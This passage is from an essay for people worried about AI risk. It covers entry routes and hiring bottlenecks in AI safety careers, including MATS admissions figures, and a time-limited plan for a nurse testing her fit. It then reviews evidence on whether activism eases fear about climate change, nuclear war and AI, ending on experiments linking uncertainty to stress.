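People can improve their odds of helping rather than doing harm before they commit to a career. The reader who blamed safety research for speeding up AI advised newcomers not to start until they could explain why past work had done harm and how they would avoid repeating it. That is hard to do, because experts still disagree about the effects of past work. But newcomers can at least ask who will use their results and whether those results would also make a system more powerful or easier to sell.

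The same reader preferred theoretical research with no direct commercial use, and worried that work on today's models draws people away from the harder problem of superintelligence. But a method that no company wants may never protect anyone. Work on better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases is less likely to be wasted, because those defences would be useful whether alignment is easy or hard, and even if the sceptics are right about superintelligence. This work may still be risky, since research on a weakness can help attackers as well as defenders.

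Information is most valuable when the odds are close to even. Suppose some work is equally likely to lower or raise the risk by *x*, and a person can first consult well-informed critics who judge correctly 80% of the time. If the person goes ahead only when the critics approve, there is a 40% chance of doing good and a 10% chance of doing harm, so the expected reduction in risk rises from zero to 0.3*x*. If the work already had a 90% chance of helping, the same advice would be worth nothing, because the work would still have a 69% chance of helping after the critics objected, and the person would go ahead anyway.

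An employee of an AI company may underestimate the harm of speeding up development, and a campaigner for a pause may underestimate the harm of stopping safety research, so consulting both is more useful than consulting two people who agree. Small, reversible steps also let a person change course if the results are bad, which isn't possible after publishing a dangerous technique.

Acting alone is riskiest when many people could take the same step. Suppose ten people separately consider publishing a technique that would do harm, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes it is about 65%. Bostrom and two colleagues named this the unilateralist's curse. If the ten agreed to publish only when at least six of them approved, the chance would fall to about one in 7,000. Both figures assume that people make their mistakes independently,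 so requiring a majority would help much less if the members had all learned about AI from the same few writers.

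## Whose skills are wanted and what others can do

The nurse might settle both doubts in favour of AI safety and then find that no organisation in the field will hire a nurse. These organisations complain that they are short of people, yet they turn away most applicants. A worried person needs to know why before deciding what a rejection, or the fear of one, implies about their own usefulness.

### How people get in

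Would-be researchers have a fairly standard route. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train people for the field, described it in April 2026 in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*. They take an introductory course from BlueDot, learn machine learning at the ARENA bootcamp, do a supervised project through the SPAR programme, and then apply to MATS. After that, they look for a junior research job.

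Each MATS fellow spends 12 weeks on a project with an established researcher. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS (2026) offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. Promising fellows can apply for another six months of funding, which MATS has recently granted to about 80% of applicants. AI companies also run programmes, such as the five-month fellowship that OpenAI (2026) scheduled to begin in September.

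Places are scarce. MATS reportedly accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024. For summer 2026 it made offers to 5.7%, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of its admissions data.

| Stage, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Scored well enough for mentors to look at them | 804 | 36.5% |
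| Got as far as a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Of the people who chose the policy and strategy track, 3.8% got an offer, compared with 6.4% of those who chose empirical research, though applicants could choose several tracks.

This is partly because many more people now apply. MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, up from 878 three cohorts earlier, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* A commenter on *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* guessed that acceptance rates across the field had barely changed in two years because programmes had grown too. Pivotal, for example, went from 15 places to 38. The commenter may be right about other programmes, but the number of places at MATS doesn't seem to have kept up with applications.

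Kairos and Constellation expect about 20 research fellowships to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026. They extrapolated partly from data that ends in late 2024, and someone who does two fellowships probably counts twice. Even so, there can't be permanent jobs for all of them. If the field has 3,000 workers and grows by a quarter a year, it adds 750 jobs in a year, and some others open up when people leave.

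Outcomes for earlier fellows sound more encouraging. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded startups in the field. But those people faced less competition, MATS picked them partly because they looked likely to succeed, and the 80% figure doesn't separate permanent jobs from short grants. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, cites a similar figure for several other fellowships but treats it with caution. Fellows from short or remote programmes may do worse.

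### Why employers short of staff turn people away

In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They most lacked experienced researchers who could supervise others. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so even organisations with money to spend hire people who need very little supervision.

A research group can be badly short of staff and still reject hundreds of capable people. Suppose it has five senior staff, each able to supervise two juniors. It has ten junior places whether 50 good juniors apply or 5,000. Hiring one more senior researcher would let it take on two more juniors, but another good junior applicant wouldn't increase the number of places.

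A poor hire also uses up supervision that the group can't spare. Employers therefore trust the opinion of a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than a degree, an interview or even publications. They give little weight to academic references because, one employer complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Someone like the content writer, who knows nobody in the field, starts at a serious disadvantage. Much of the value of a fellowship is that a respected researcher watches the fellow work for three months.

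Employers also report a shortage of suitable applicants for jobs outside research. Kairos and Constellation say, based partly on anecdotes, that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants. They say an opening for a programme manager or chief of staff may attract hundreds of applications, but five or fewer from people with enough commitment, knowledge of the field and general competence.

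*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals who were trying to move into the field. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager said every round produced at least 20 people who seemed ready to go further straight away. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions that tested candidates' knowledge of the community's events, programmes and vocabulary rather than their ability to do the job.

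Each account comes from people with a stake in it. Kairos and Constellation were advertising a programme to fill the gap they described, and most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about the problem. The two accounts are also compatible, because an employer who requires knowledge of the field will find almost nobody qualified among hundreds of applicants, while one willing to teach it may find 20.

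Several participants quoted in *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to acquire. If they are right, many employers are screening for AI safety knowledge when judgement is harder to teach. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience described another obstacle in a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*. Several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI work, although public health staff constantly make decisions without enough information. The nurse may hear something similar.

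### What a rejection shows

MATS scores applicants to its largest track by formula. Research skills make up 50% of the total, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. If the applicant's research was in a distant field, such as wound care, MATS multiplies the research score by 0.6, so someone with equal marks in all three categories would lose a fifth of their total. A low total means that an applicant doesn't look like the researchers MATS is seeking, but they may still be able to run an office or brief a minister.

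Selection is unreliable even for research. MATS (2026) compared fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them. In three successive cohorts, the applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a coding test helped predict who got in but had almost no relation to the ratings. These comparisons cover only people who got in, so they probably understate how informative the applications are. Similarly, height hardly predicts who is the best player on a professional basketball team, even though it helps people get onto the team.

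One rejection should change a person's mind only a little, as some invented figures show. Suppose someone thinks they have a 50% chance of making a good researcher, and a fellowship accepts 15% of people who would and 2% of people who wouldn't. A rejection lowers that chance only to 46%. Five rejections would lower it to 33% if the programmes judged independently, but would lower it less if they all looked for the same things. One acceptance would raise it to 88%. Failing the first screen at MATS is more informative, since nine in ten applicants pass it.

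People who reapply to MATS do better than first-time applicants. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* The returning applicants may have improved in the meantime, or the people who reapplied may have been those who came close before. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a former fellow describes being turned down by several programmes before MATS accepted them, and then giving a spotlight talk at its symposium.

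Trying again takes time, though. MATS estimates that its first form takes one to two hours, but yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, recorded 22 hours on a MATS application that ended without an offer, including 13 on forms for particular mentors. Many rejected candidates are also told little or nothing about why, so they can't tell whether they lack a skill or narrowly missed out. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated on 9 September 2026, offers organisations template letters that point people towards other ways to improve or contribute.

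### What AI does to the skills and the time

Teichman's interviewees said AI was already changing whom they wanted to hire. Senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed. Juniors tend to accept it, and someone has to rewrite it later. The employers expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. They expected to want more people who have research taste (a sense of which questions are worth pursuing), can direct AI systems, or work well with others.

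This is awkward for newcomers, because people usually develop that judgement by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. It also makes older advice harder to follow. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that strong software engineers could apply for some research jobs straight away, even without a machine learning background. They still can, but a strong engineer is increasingly one who can correct an AI's work. The employers' forecasts are also uncertain. When a reader asked how accurate MATS's similar 2024 report had proved, the reply was that nobody had formally checked.

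Time may also be short. Jack Clark of Anthropic has put a 60% chance on AI research being automated by the end of 2028. Someone who applied to MATS by its September 2026 deadline, won a place and took the six-month extension would finish in about October 2027. On Clark's forecast, they would more likely than not have less than 15 months before AI could do the research they had trained for. A nurse who first needed two years to learn machine learning might never start such research. Kairos and Constellation also think safety research may be automated sooner than most other work in the field.

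In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Todd described three possibilities he plans for: AI automates its own research within one to four years; this happens in the early 2030s, and progress then depends on building more chips; or progress stalls for a long time. He thinks people should ask when they could do the most good, which may not be when AGI arrives. There could be important work for 10 or 15 years afterwards.

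He compares jobs by their impact, how satisfying they are, the skills and connections they build, how well the person would do them compared with other people, and what they would teach the person about which work suits them. The less time someone expects to have, the more immediate impact should count, which favours skills they already have. A lawyer who could start legal work next month may be more useful doing that than retraining as a programmer and ending up mediocre at it.

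80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* advises people to stay ahead of automation by learning skills that AI will make more valuable. Todd is more specific in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, a discussion of his 2026 book with his colleague Qureshi (2026). He favours skills that are hard to automate, such as complex physical work and dealing with people, and skills that make AI systems more useful, such as reviewing their code. He gives the example of radiologists, whose employment has risen despite years of predictions that AI would replace them. They spend only about a third of their time analysing images. Todd also lists caring for people, which gives the nurse reason to think that nursing will stay valuable and that her skills could be useful elsewhere.

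### Routes without technical skill

*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* reports wide agreement that research isn't the most neglected work in the field, yet nearly all the entry programmes are for researchers. Kairos and Constellation counted about seven programmes for non-researchers, with around 300 places in 2026. They added the Generator Residency, which took 27 people that summer.

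**Operations** covers finance, hiring, events and everything else that keeps an organisation running. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, employers readily hire outsiders for work such as finance and law, but usually want someone who knows the field for work such as running programmes. An accountant from outside the field may therefore find a job more easily than a project manager would. A good head of operations might let an organisation take on several more researchers, but this effect is hypothetical and not based on measurement.

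**Policy** employers want people who know how government works, and many want experience gained inside it. Jobs may also require living in Washington or Brussels, a particular citizenship or a law degree. In *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy*, someone who had expected the switch to take years describes finding a job within three months in 2023. Competition has grown since then, and people who fail to find a job are less likely to write about it. Political campaigns are easier to enter. 80,000 Hours says they require no particular credentials, but warns that the pay is low, the work is insecure and winning could do harm.

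The results of policy work are hard to measure. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites one grantmaker who said that feedback is so slow and weak that even experienced advocates can't tell which of their actions helped, and often disagree about it. Volunteers who contact legislators have the same problem. The Australian teacher could count letters and meetings, but would find it much harder to learn whether a meeting changed a vote.

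Todd thinks **communication** is one of the biggest shortages. In a comment on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026), Cathy Bogaart, who has more than 20 years' experience in communications and has worked for AI safety organisations, said she had also heard that the field needs people like her but had seen no sign of the shortage in her own job search. Several people had advised Emily Marais, a freelance web developer, to write publicly to get noticed. Ben West, who hires for such roles, replied that people should usually show they can do the job they want, which often doesn't involve writing.

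**Volunteering** gave Marais a way to do that. In six months Marais redesigned the events page of AISafety.com, rebuilt another organisation's website, took a course, went to conferences and treated paid work "like a side project". By June 2026 Marais had promising leads but no confirmed contract. The rebuilt website was meant to persuade more visitors to act. Its owners could test this by comparing figures from before and after the change, but Marais reports none. Marais had also heard of people being exploited because they care about the cause and need to work unpaid to get paid work later. A commenter worried that the field was selecting people who could afford a long period of uncertainty rather than those who could contribute most.

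Volunteering sometimes leads to a job. One organiser wrote in a comment on *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that they found many of their best staff by watching which volunteers got things done. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes how a former school principal moved into a full-time AI safety role over about a year.

**Donating** takes the least time, but its value depends on whether the field is short of money. Todd told Qureshi that METR had about 30 promising projects and enough staff to start one or two each quarter. At that rate, getting through the list would take between four and eight years. A donation would speed this up only if METR could find people to hire, and Kairos and Constellation think people are scarcer than funding. A small donation may help most when it goes to a project that the big funders can't support. One foundation,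 Coefficient Giving, probably provides more than half of the field's philanthropic money, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that the foundation avoids whole categories of project. Qureshi's summary doesn't include any measurement of how much donating, spreading ideas or building political support reduces the risk.

Helping other people find jobs produces results that are easier to count. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations and traced about 181 recent hires to its job board. The count doesn't show how many of them would have found the same job anyway, or what they achieved in it. The organisations also reported more weak candidates from the board than in 2024.

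### A test with an end

Unlike Todd's three-month route, the plan below specifies when a person has failed and may stop. It is for a nurse who works full time, can spare five hours a week and wants to keep her salary. The numbers are a matter of judgement, and she can change them, but should do so before she starts.

1. **Set the limits.** She writes down an end date 12 weeks away and a maximum of 60 hours, and tells a friend both.
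2. **Learn enough to choose (15 hours, weeks 1 to 3).** She takes a short introductory course and picks one problem where a nurse knows things that most people in the field don't. Preparing for engineered pandemics is a good candidate.
3. **Ask five people (5 hours, weeks 4 and 5).** She talks to people who run projects on that problem and asks what they can't get done. If none of them can name a task that she could do, she stops here, having spent 20 hours.
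4. **Do one task (25 hours, weeks 6 to 10).** It should be something that one of them wants and will use, such as checking whether a plan for protective equipment would work on a real ward. They agree in advance what a good result would look like.
5. **Apply (15 hours, weeks 11 and 12).** She applies for two or three suitable jobs or programmes. One of them could be a short trial, like the funded three-day workshop for experienced professionals that *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes.

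On the end date, she continues for another 12 weeks only if the person she did the task for wants more of her work, or an employer has invited her to an interview or work test. Otherwise she stops, even if some applications are still open. She stops early if the search has made her sleep badly or struggle on her shifts for two weeks. After stopping, she can give a fixed amount of money or time each month, or nothing. She doesn't look again for a year unless someone makes her a definite offer.

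The rule counts signs of interest and ignores rejections because a rejection is weak evidence. Some people who would have succeeded with more time, as the school principal did, will still stop because of the rule. A longer test would identify more of them, but everyone else would spend longer on unsuccessful work.

A web developer can skip most of the learning and start with the task, since organisations already know what a website is for. The main danger is endless unpaid work. The developer could offer one free project of up to 40 hours, agree beforehand on a figure it should improve, such as the share of visitors who sign up, and record that figure before and after. They would then offer paid work to ten organisations. If none agreed to pay by the end of the 12 weeks, the developer would return to commercial clients and do no more free work for a year. Under this rule, Marais would have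 stopped long before June. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on what became of the promising leads.

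## Whether taking action eases the fear

Under her plan, the nurse will stop early if the search makes her sleep badly. The PauseAI volunteer who tells recruits that "action is the antidote to anxiety" would expect her to sleep better. Nobody seems to have tested this claim on people who fear an AI catastrophe. A proper test would measure their fear before they started to act and again some months later, and compare them with equally frightened people who had not acted. The nearest evidence comes from people worried about climate change or nuclear war, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

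Personal accounts from people worried about AI are mixed. One volunteer spent about a year donating and helping online while growing more anxious, then broke down in the shower one evening. The volunteer then started a local PauseAI group in Arizona, terrified that strangers would mock anyone handing out flyers, but almost everyone was nice. A state legislator drafted an AI transparency bill after a single meeting. The volunteer no longer feels anxious about the end of the world, but still reports being "anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't". The anxiety about taking action comes mainly from having to talk to people and prepare presentations.

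Another person in the same online discussion had felt better after turning away from the subject, but the dread came back stronger when they decided to get involved. Meeting calm and determined campaigners at a PauseAI conference then helped them cope.

### What the theories predict

In 1992 Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model, which explains why frightening health warnings lead some people to act and others to look away. In the model, people who hear a warning make two judgements:

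1. **Threat.** They judge how bad the danger is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they stop thinking about it.
2. **Efficacy.** If the danger seems serious, they become afraid and judge whether they can do anything that works.

People who believe they can do something effective about a danger try to control it, for example by giving up smoking. Others try to control their fear instead. They may deny the danger, avoid the subject or decide that warnings about it are manipulative.

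Psychologists often call the belief that one can perform an action self-efficacy, and the belief that the action will work response efficacy. *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change* traces this distinction to the psychologist Albert Bandura. Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can succeed. A person worried about AI may have one of these beliefs without the others. Almost anyone can email a politician, but few people will believe that their own email noticeably lowers the risk. It is easier to believe that a large campaign might.

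The content writer thought the threat was severe and barely believed she could do anything about it. She did not deny the danger, but she spent a month looking for experts who predicted something milder. In Witte's terms, she was trying to control the fear.

The evidence for Witte's model is mixed. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. Frightening messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, as the model predicts. But messages without this advice did not backfire on average, so doubting that one can help seems to make action less likely without reliably causing denial.

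A large American experiment also suggests that believing action can work matters more than fear. The Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *How to motivate collective action on climate* reports that researchers tested 17 ways of encouraging more than 30,000 people to take collective action, such as joining a protest or writing to a representative. The most successful gave examples of past campaigns that had influenced policy. Information meant to make people feel guilty had no significant effect, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). The same may be true of AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI's risks on 1,063 people. Harm to jobs and children did best, and existential risk was the theme least likely to mobilise people. The researchers suggest this is because people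 avoid thinking about death.

Witte's model explains who will act but gives little reason to expect that acting will calm them. Someone who puts on a seat belt is safer at once and can stop worrying, but writing to a politician about AI leaves a person in almost the same danger. They will feel relief only if they believe the letter helped or if writing it does them good in some other way.

Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman's *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984) distinguishes problem-focused coping, which tries to change the situation, from emotion-focused coping, which tries to change how a person feels about it. A student who is afraid of failing an exam can revise, but once she has handed in her paper, revising is useless and an evening with friends will do her more good. The theory predicts that working on a problem helps most when a person can change it, and that someone who keeps working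 on a problem they can't change will become frustrated.

The risk from AI is mostly beyond any one person's control. Even on the highest estimate, a career has about a one-in-3,500 chance of changing the outcome. Lazarus and Folkman's theory therefore predicts that a person who measures success by the size of the risk will get little relief from working on it. But they can control smaller tasks, such as finishing a report by Friday, and may get some satisfaction from those.

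In a 2012 study of 293 Swedish 12-year-olds, Maria Ojala found that children who coped with climate change by thinking about what they could do, or by doing it, tended to have more negative feelings in general. Children who used meaning-focused coping, such as trusting that other people were also working on the problem, tended to have fewer. Both groups did more for the environment, so the children who felt better had not simply stopped caring.

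Researchers have begun to apply these theories to AI, but mostly to worry about having to learn and use it. *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* uses Lazarus and Folkman's theory to explain why people who doubt their ability to cope may avoid AI tools. *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students* uses a model closely related to Witte's to study whether more anxious students are also more eager to learn about AI. A student can reduce that kind of threat by taking a course, but can't reduce the risk of extinction that way.

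### What surveys of climate anxiety found

For *Climate change anxiety and mental health*, Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues (2022) surveyed 284 American students in late 2020. They asked how much worry about climate change disturbed the students' sleep, concentration and emotions, and whether it interfered with their work and relationships. They also measured symptoms of depression and generalised anxiety. They counted habits such as recycling and saving energy as individual action, and activities such as protesting or organising petitions as collective action.

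Among students who took little collective action, each extra point on the five-point scale for disturbed thoughts and feelings was associated with 3.3 more points on a 24-point depression scale. Among those who took a lot, it was associated with only 0.9 more points, a link that could have been due to chance. Individual action made no such difference. This is the main evidence for the idea that collective action protects people from the effects of climate anxiety.

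The evidence that taking action eases the fear is weaker than it sounds. Collective action made no clear difference to the link between climate anxiety and symptoms of generalised anxiety, and activists had more climate anxiety than other students. Schwartz and colleagues also tested eight combinations of worry, action and symptoms, and only one gave a significant result. If the tests had been independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result would still have been about one in three.

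In Ohio State University's *A balancing act* (2024), Sarah Lowe, one of the researchers, said collective action might help because it connects people with others who share their values. She said it may also give them more hope and self-efficacy, particularly if they see their actions having an effect, but warned that activists can burn out.

Other surveys have found the opposite. In *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*, people who took more individual action were less distressed, while those who took more collective action were more distressed. An earlier study found the same pattern after severe bushfires. *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults* reports that the more committed activists believed more strongly in their own and their group's efficacy, but worried more and had poorer mental health. *Scoping review*, a review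 of research on young people, found three studies that linked greater climate anxiety to hope or a sense of agency, and two that linked it to pessimism or low self-efficacy.

*Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action* (Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest survey, which covered 12,246 people, mostly students, in 32 countries. More anxious people had lower wellbeing in every country except Japan. They were also more likely to have attended a climate protest, but this link was clear in only 12 countries, most of them European, democratic and fairly rich. Elsewhere, people may lack the money, opportunity or political freedom to protest.

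Ogunbode and colleagues compared anxiety and climate protest across countries, but did not test whether protesting made anyone less anxious. Anxiety was more closely linked to protest in richer countries. If protesting protected people, anxiety should have been less closely linked to low wellbeing in those countries, but it wasn't. This is weak evidence that protesting doesn't protect people, because rich and poor countries differ in many other ways and most participants had not protested. Even in the Netherlands, which had the largest share of protesters, only about a third had been to a climate protest in the past year.

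### Why these surveys can't show what action does

A one-time survey can't separate the effect of acting from differences that already existed between people who act and people who don't. Suppose people who join a campaign start at seven on a ten-point scale of fear, and those who stay out start at five. If campaigning lowers fear by one point, campaigners will score six in a later survey and the others still five, so campaigning will seem to raise fear.

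Surveys of current members can also overstate how much campaigning eases fear. If the most frightened members burn out and leave, those who remain will be calmer on average than the original group, even if campaigning has no effect on fear. People with money, free time and supportive friends may also find it easier both to stay calm and to take part.

There is evidence that fear leads to action. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, a British study, found that more anxious people were more likely to be activists. *From individual resilience to collective response* describes a theory that people who feel threatened persuade themselves that they can reduce the threat because believing this helps them cope. If so, a campaigner's confidence may be a result of their fear rather than a cure for it.

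One way to avoid the problem is to compare each person with themselves over time. In one study, 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand answered questions five times, a month apart, to test whether changes in a person's behaviour came before changes in their anxiety. The study concluded that taking action was unlikely to reduce climate anxiety, or anxiety to increase action. But it measured sustainable behaviour in general, and few participants had much anxiety to reduce.

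Random assignment would be better still, because the people who act would then be, on average, as anxious beforehand as those who don't. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, points out that most research on the benefits of collective action has studied people who chose to take part. If PauseAI had more applicants than places for a volunteer training day, it could choose who attends by lottery and ask all the applicants about their fear, sleep and work beforehand, after three months and after a year. A similar lottery for a social event unrelated to AI would show whether any benefit came from the campaigning or just from being with other people.

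### Following activists for a year

The most detailed recent study is *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 151 environmental activists and volunteers and 90 other people in the UK, all aged 16 to 35, over a year from early 2024. The table shows how the activists and volunteers differed from the others at each follow-up, after adjusting for each person's starting score. The measures use different scales, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

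| Measure | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 5.6 higher | 2.2 higher |
| Symptoms of depression and anxiety | 3.7 lower | No clear difference |
| Connection with other people | 6.4 higher | No clear difference |
| Hope about climate change | 11.1 higher | No clear difference |
| Distress about climate change | 5.4 higher | No clear difference |
| Interference of that distress with daily life | No clear difference | 5.5 lower |

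At six months, the activists and volunteers were doing better in most ways but were more distressed about the climate. The extra distress was among the activists, not the people who did practical volunteering. Between six and 12 months, their climate distress fell compared with everyone else's. By the end of the year, it interfered less with their sleep, work and relationships, though most of the other gains had faded.

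In group discussions and journals, participants gave mixed accounts of whether taking action eased their fear. One said that dread and anger "start to fade a little bit" as people get more involved. Another wrote that they felt they weren't doing enough. People who weren't involved often felt powerless, and many said they didn't know what to do or knew nobody who took part.

Thompson and colleagues tested whether closer connection with others and greater hope explained the improvement in wellbeing. Connection accounted for about an eighth of it. But people who gained more connection or hope tended to end the year with more climate distress. Connection may therefore improve campaigners' wellbeing without easing their fear.

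The study has serious limits. The activists had started before the first survey, so the study can't show how starting activism affects a frightened person. Nearly half of the participants had dropped out by the end, and those who burned out may have been more likely to leave. The six-month survey took place during the hottest summer on record, while British activists were facing long prison sentences, and those events could explain the rise in distress. Because the researchers tested many outcomes, a few of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

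In *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, Benoit, Lowe and colleagues (2025) reported a randomised trial in which participants watched videos but took no action. Each of the 1,039 participants, Americans aged 14 to 18, watched one of three videos lasting under two minutes. The same teenage girl appeared in all three. In one, she described what she and others had achieved, such as persuading the mayor to add bike lanes. In another, she said that nobody cared and she didn't know what to do. In the third, she talked about a favourite book.

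The video about achievements made viewers more hopeful and more confident that they could help, but it did not make them less anxious than the other viewers or more likely to say they would act. Anxiety scores fell in all three groups, most clearly in the group that heard about the book. The reported comparisons between groups are hard to reconcile, so the clearer drop in that group may mean little. But nothing in the trial suggests that feeling able to help is enough to calm people.

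Fear and motivation can also exist together, and becoming more determined is a benefit even if the fear remains. In *Hope and Fear*, a survey of older teenagers in northern California, 84% said they felt nervous about climate change and 71% said they felt determined.

### Fear of nuclear war

Psychologists had a similar debate in the 1980s. *Understanding youths' concerns about climate change* notes that people now talk about climate anxiety much as they once talked about fear of nuclear war. Nuclear war may be a closer parallel to AI than climate change is, since nuclear war and AI could both kill most of humanity in a short time, and ordinary people have no direct control over either.

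In 1983 Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared anti-nuclear activists, survivalists preparing for a war, and members of the public. Activists tended to believe that people could prevent a nuclear war, while survivalists tended to believe people could live through one. Each group had taken the kind of action it thought would work, as Witte's model would later predict.

The activists do not seem to have been calmer about the danger. Susan Fiske's 1987 review of the research found that most Americans rarely worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it, while activists thought and worried about it more often and had more faith in political action. In 1986 Michael Newcomb reported that, among 722 young adults, those who were more anxious about nuclear weapons and accidents were more depressed, felt more powerless and were less satisfied with life. These surveys have the same weakness as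 the climate surveys, since people may have become activists because they were worried.

Klaus Boehnke and Becky Wong followed young Germans for 21 years, starting in 1985. Schwartz and colleagues cite their work as a sign that activism may be linked to better mental health in the long run. But the Cold War ended a few years after the study began, which made nuclear war seem less likely even to people who had never protested. People who campaign about AI can't count on a similar drop in the threat they fear.

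### Feeling that help is a drop in the ocean

Even effective action can feel useless. In experiments published in 2015, Daniel Västfjäll, Paul Slovic and Marcus Mayorga asked people how good they would feel about helping a child in need. People expected to feel less good when they were also shown children they could not help. The researchers called this effect pseudoinefficacy. It is a mistake in the sense that helping the first child does just as much good whether or not other children remain in need.

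Some of the most distressed students in the survey by Schwartz and colleagues recycled and saved energy, but wrote that such choices were far too small to matter compared with what corporations and governments were doing. Most of them gave few details of any collective action. One wished there were a group to join, but the pandemic had made it hard to meet people.

A person working on AI risk has an even harder time. Someone who averts 50 microdooms saves 400,000 lives on average, but will almost certainly never be able to identify anyone they saved. If they compare their effect with the whole danger, it will feel like nothing. They may feel better if they compare it with what would have happened otherwise, or judge a piece of work by whether somebody used it.

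Feelings of uselessness are sometimes accurate. A volunteer whose letters nobody reads is right to think the letters achieve nothing. Pseudoinefficacy is a mistake only when the action does some good and the person discounts that good because the rest of the problem remains.

### Which actions look likeliest to help

People who work on catastrophic risks take more action than almost anyone, yet more than half of Greenberg's respondents reported anxiety. They might have been more anxious in other jobs, and some said that starting the work had calmed them. But if action were an "antidote", fewer of them should have been anxious. A full-time job can also bring rejection, insecurity and long hours, which an evening a week with a local group usually doesn't.

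The action most likely to help is a small task that a person does with others and can finish. The case for acting with others is strongest, since Thompson and colleagues linked it to better wellbeing, though not to less fear. The case for choosing a task with a visible result rests more on coping theory and the experiments on pseudoinefficacy. Running a stall with a local group for one Saturday meets both conditions. Emailing politicians alone may not, as the Australian IT worker found when the first meeting left them demoralised.

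Joining a group can make the fear worse if the group mostly discusses how bad things are. *The bidirectional relationship between interpersonal climate change discussion and climate change anxiety* reports that, in both the United States and China, people who talked more about climate change later became more anxious, and anxious people later talked about it more. A worried person may do better in a group that finishes its task and then talks about something else.

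Action looks most promising for people who feel powerless and alone. The content writer, for example, could think of nothing to do, and her friends and family thought her fear was ridiculous. A few hours of useful writing for a campaign would give her a task and some people who took her seriously. AI probably won't seem less frightening to her after a month, and it might seem more so. Better signs that the work was helping would be sleeping well, looking for a job she liked and starting to save again.

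People who already spend most evenings on the problem, or who can no longer sleep or work because of the fear, have less to gain from doing more and may need a rest. The PauseAI volunteer tells recruits in an acute crisis that getting well should be their first priority and that the work will continue while they recover.

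## Why uncertainty is hard to bear and what treatment offers

After resting, a frightened person still won't know whether AI is going to kill them, and not knowing can be harder to bear than bad news. They have to stay ready for both outcomes, whereas someone who knows a loss is coming can grieve and make plans. They may also go over the whole question again whenever they hear something new.

In early experiments, rats given a series of electric shocks showed less stress if they could predict or control when the shocks would come. In later experiments, people also felt more pain and stress when they couldn't predict what was about to happen. But most of these experiments compared complete predictability with complete unpredictability, so they couldn't show how stress changes with the odds of something bad happening.

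### The snake under the rock

In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) had 45 healthy volunteers play a guessing game on a computer. In each round, a volunteer saw one of two rocks and had about a second to guess whether there was a snake under it. The answer appeared about a second later. A correct guess earned five pence, but if there was a snake, the volunteer got a painful shock on the left hand whether or not they had guessed correctly.

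Each volunteer played 320 rounds and rated their stress 65 times. The chance of a snake under a particular rock was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and it changed every 26 to 38 rounds. The volunteers knew that the odds would change but not when, so they had to keep learning, and they guessed correctly 68% of the time. The researchers also measured sweating in 37 of them and pupil size in 22. They used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was in each round.

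Volunteers felt most stressed when they thought the chance of a shock was 50%. They felt less stressed when they thought a shock was very likely, even though they expected to be hurt more often. The researchers measured uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the person's estimate of the chance of a shock. This equals 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90% or 10%. Sweating and pupil size followed the same curve. Recent shocks also raised stress, so the volunteers did mind the pain itself.

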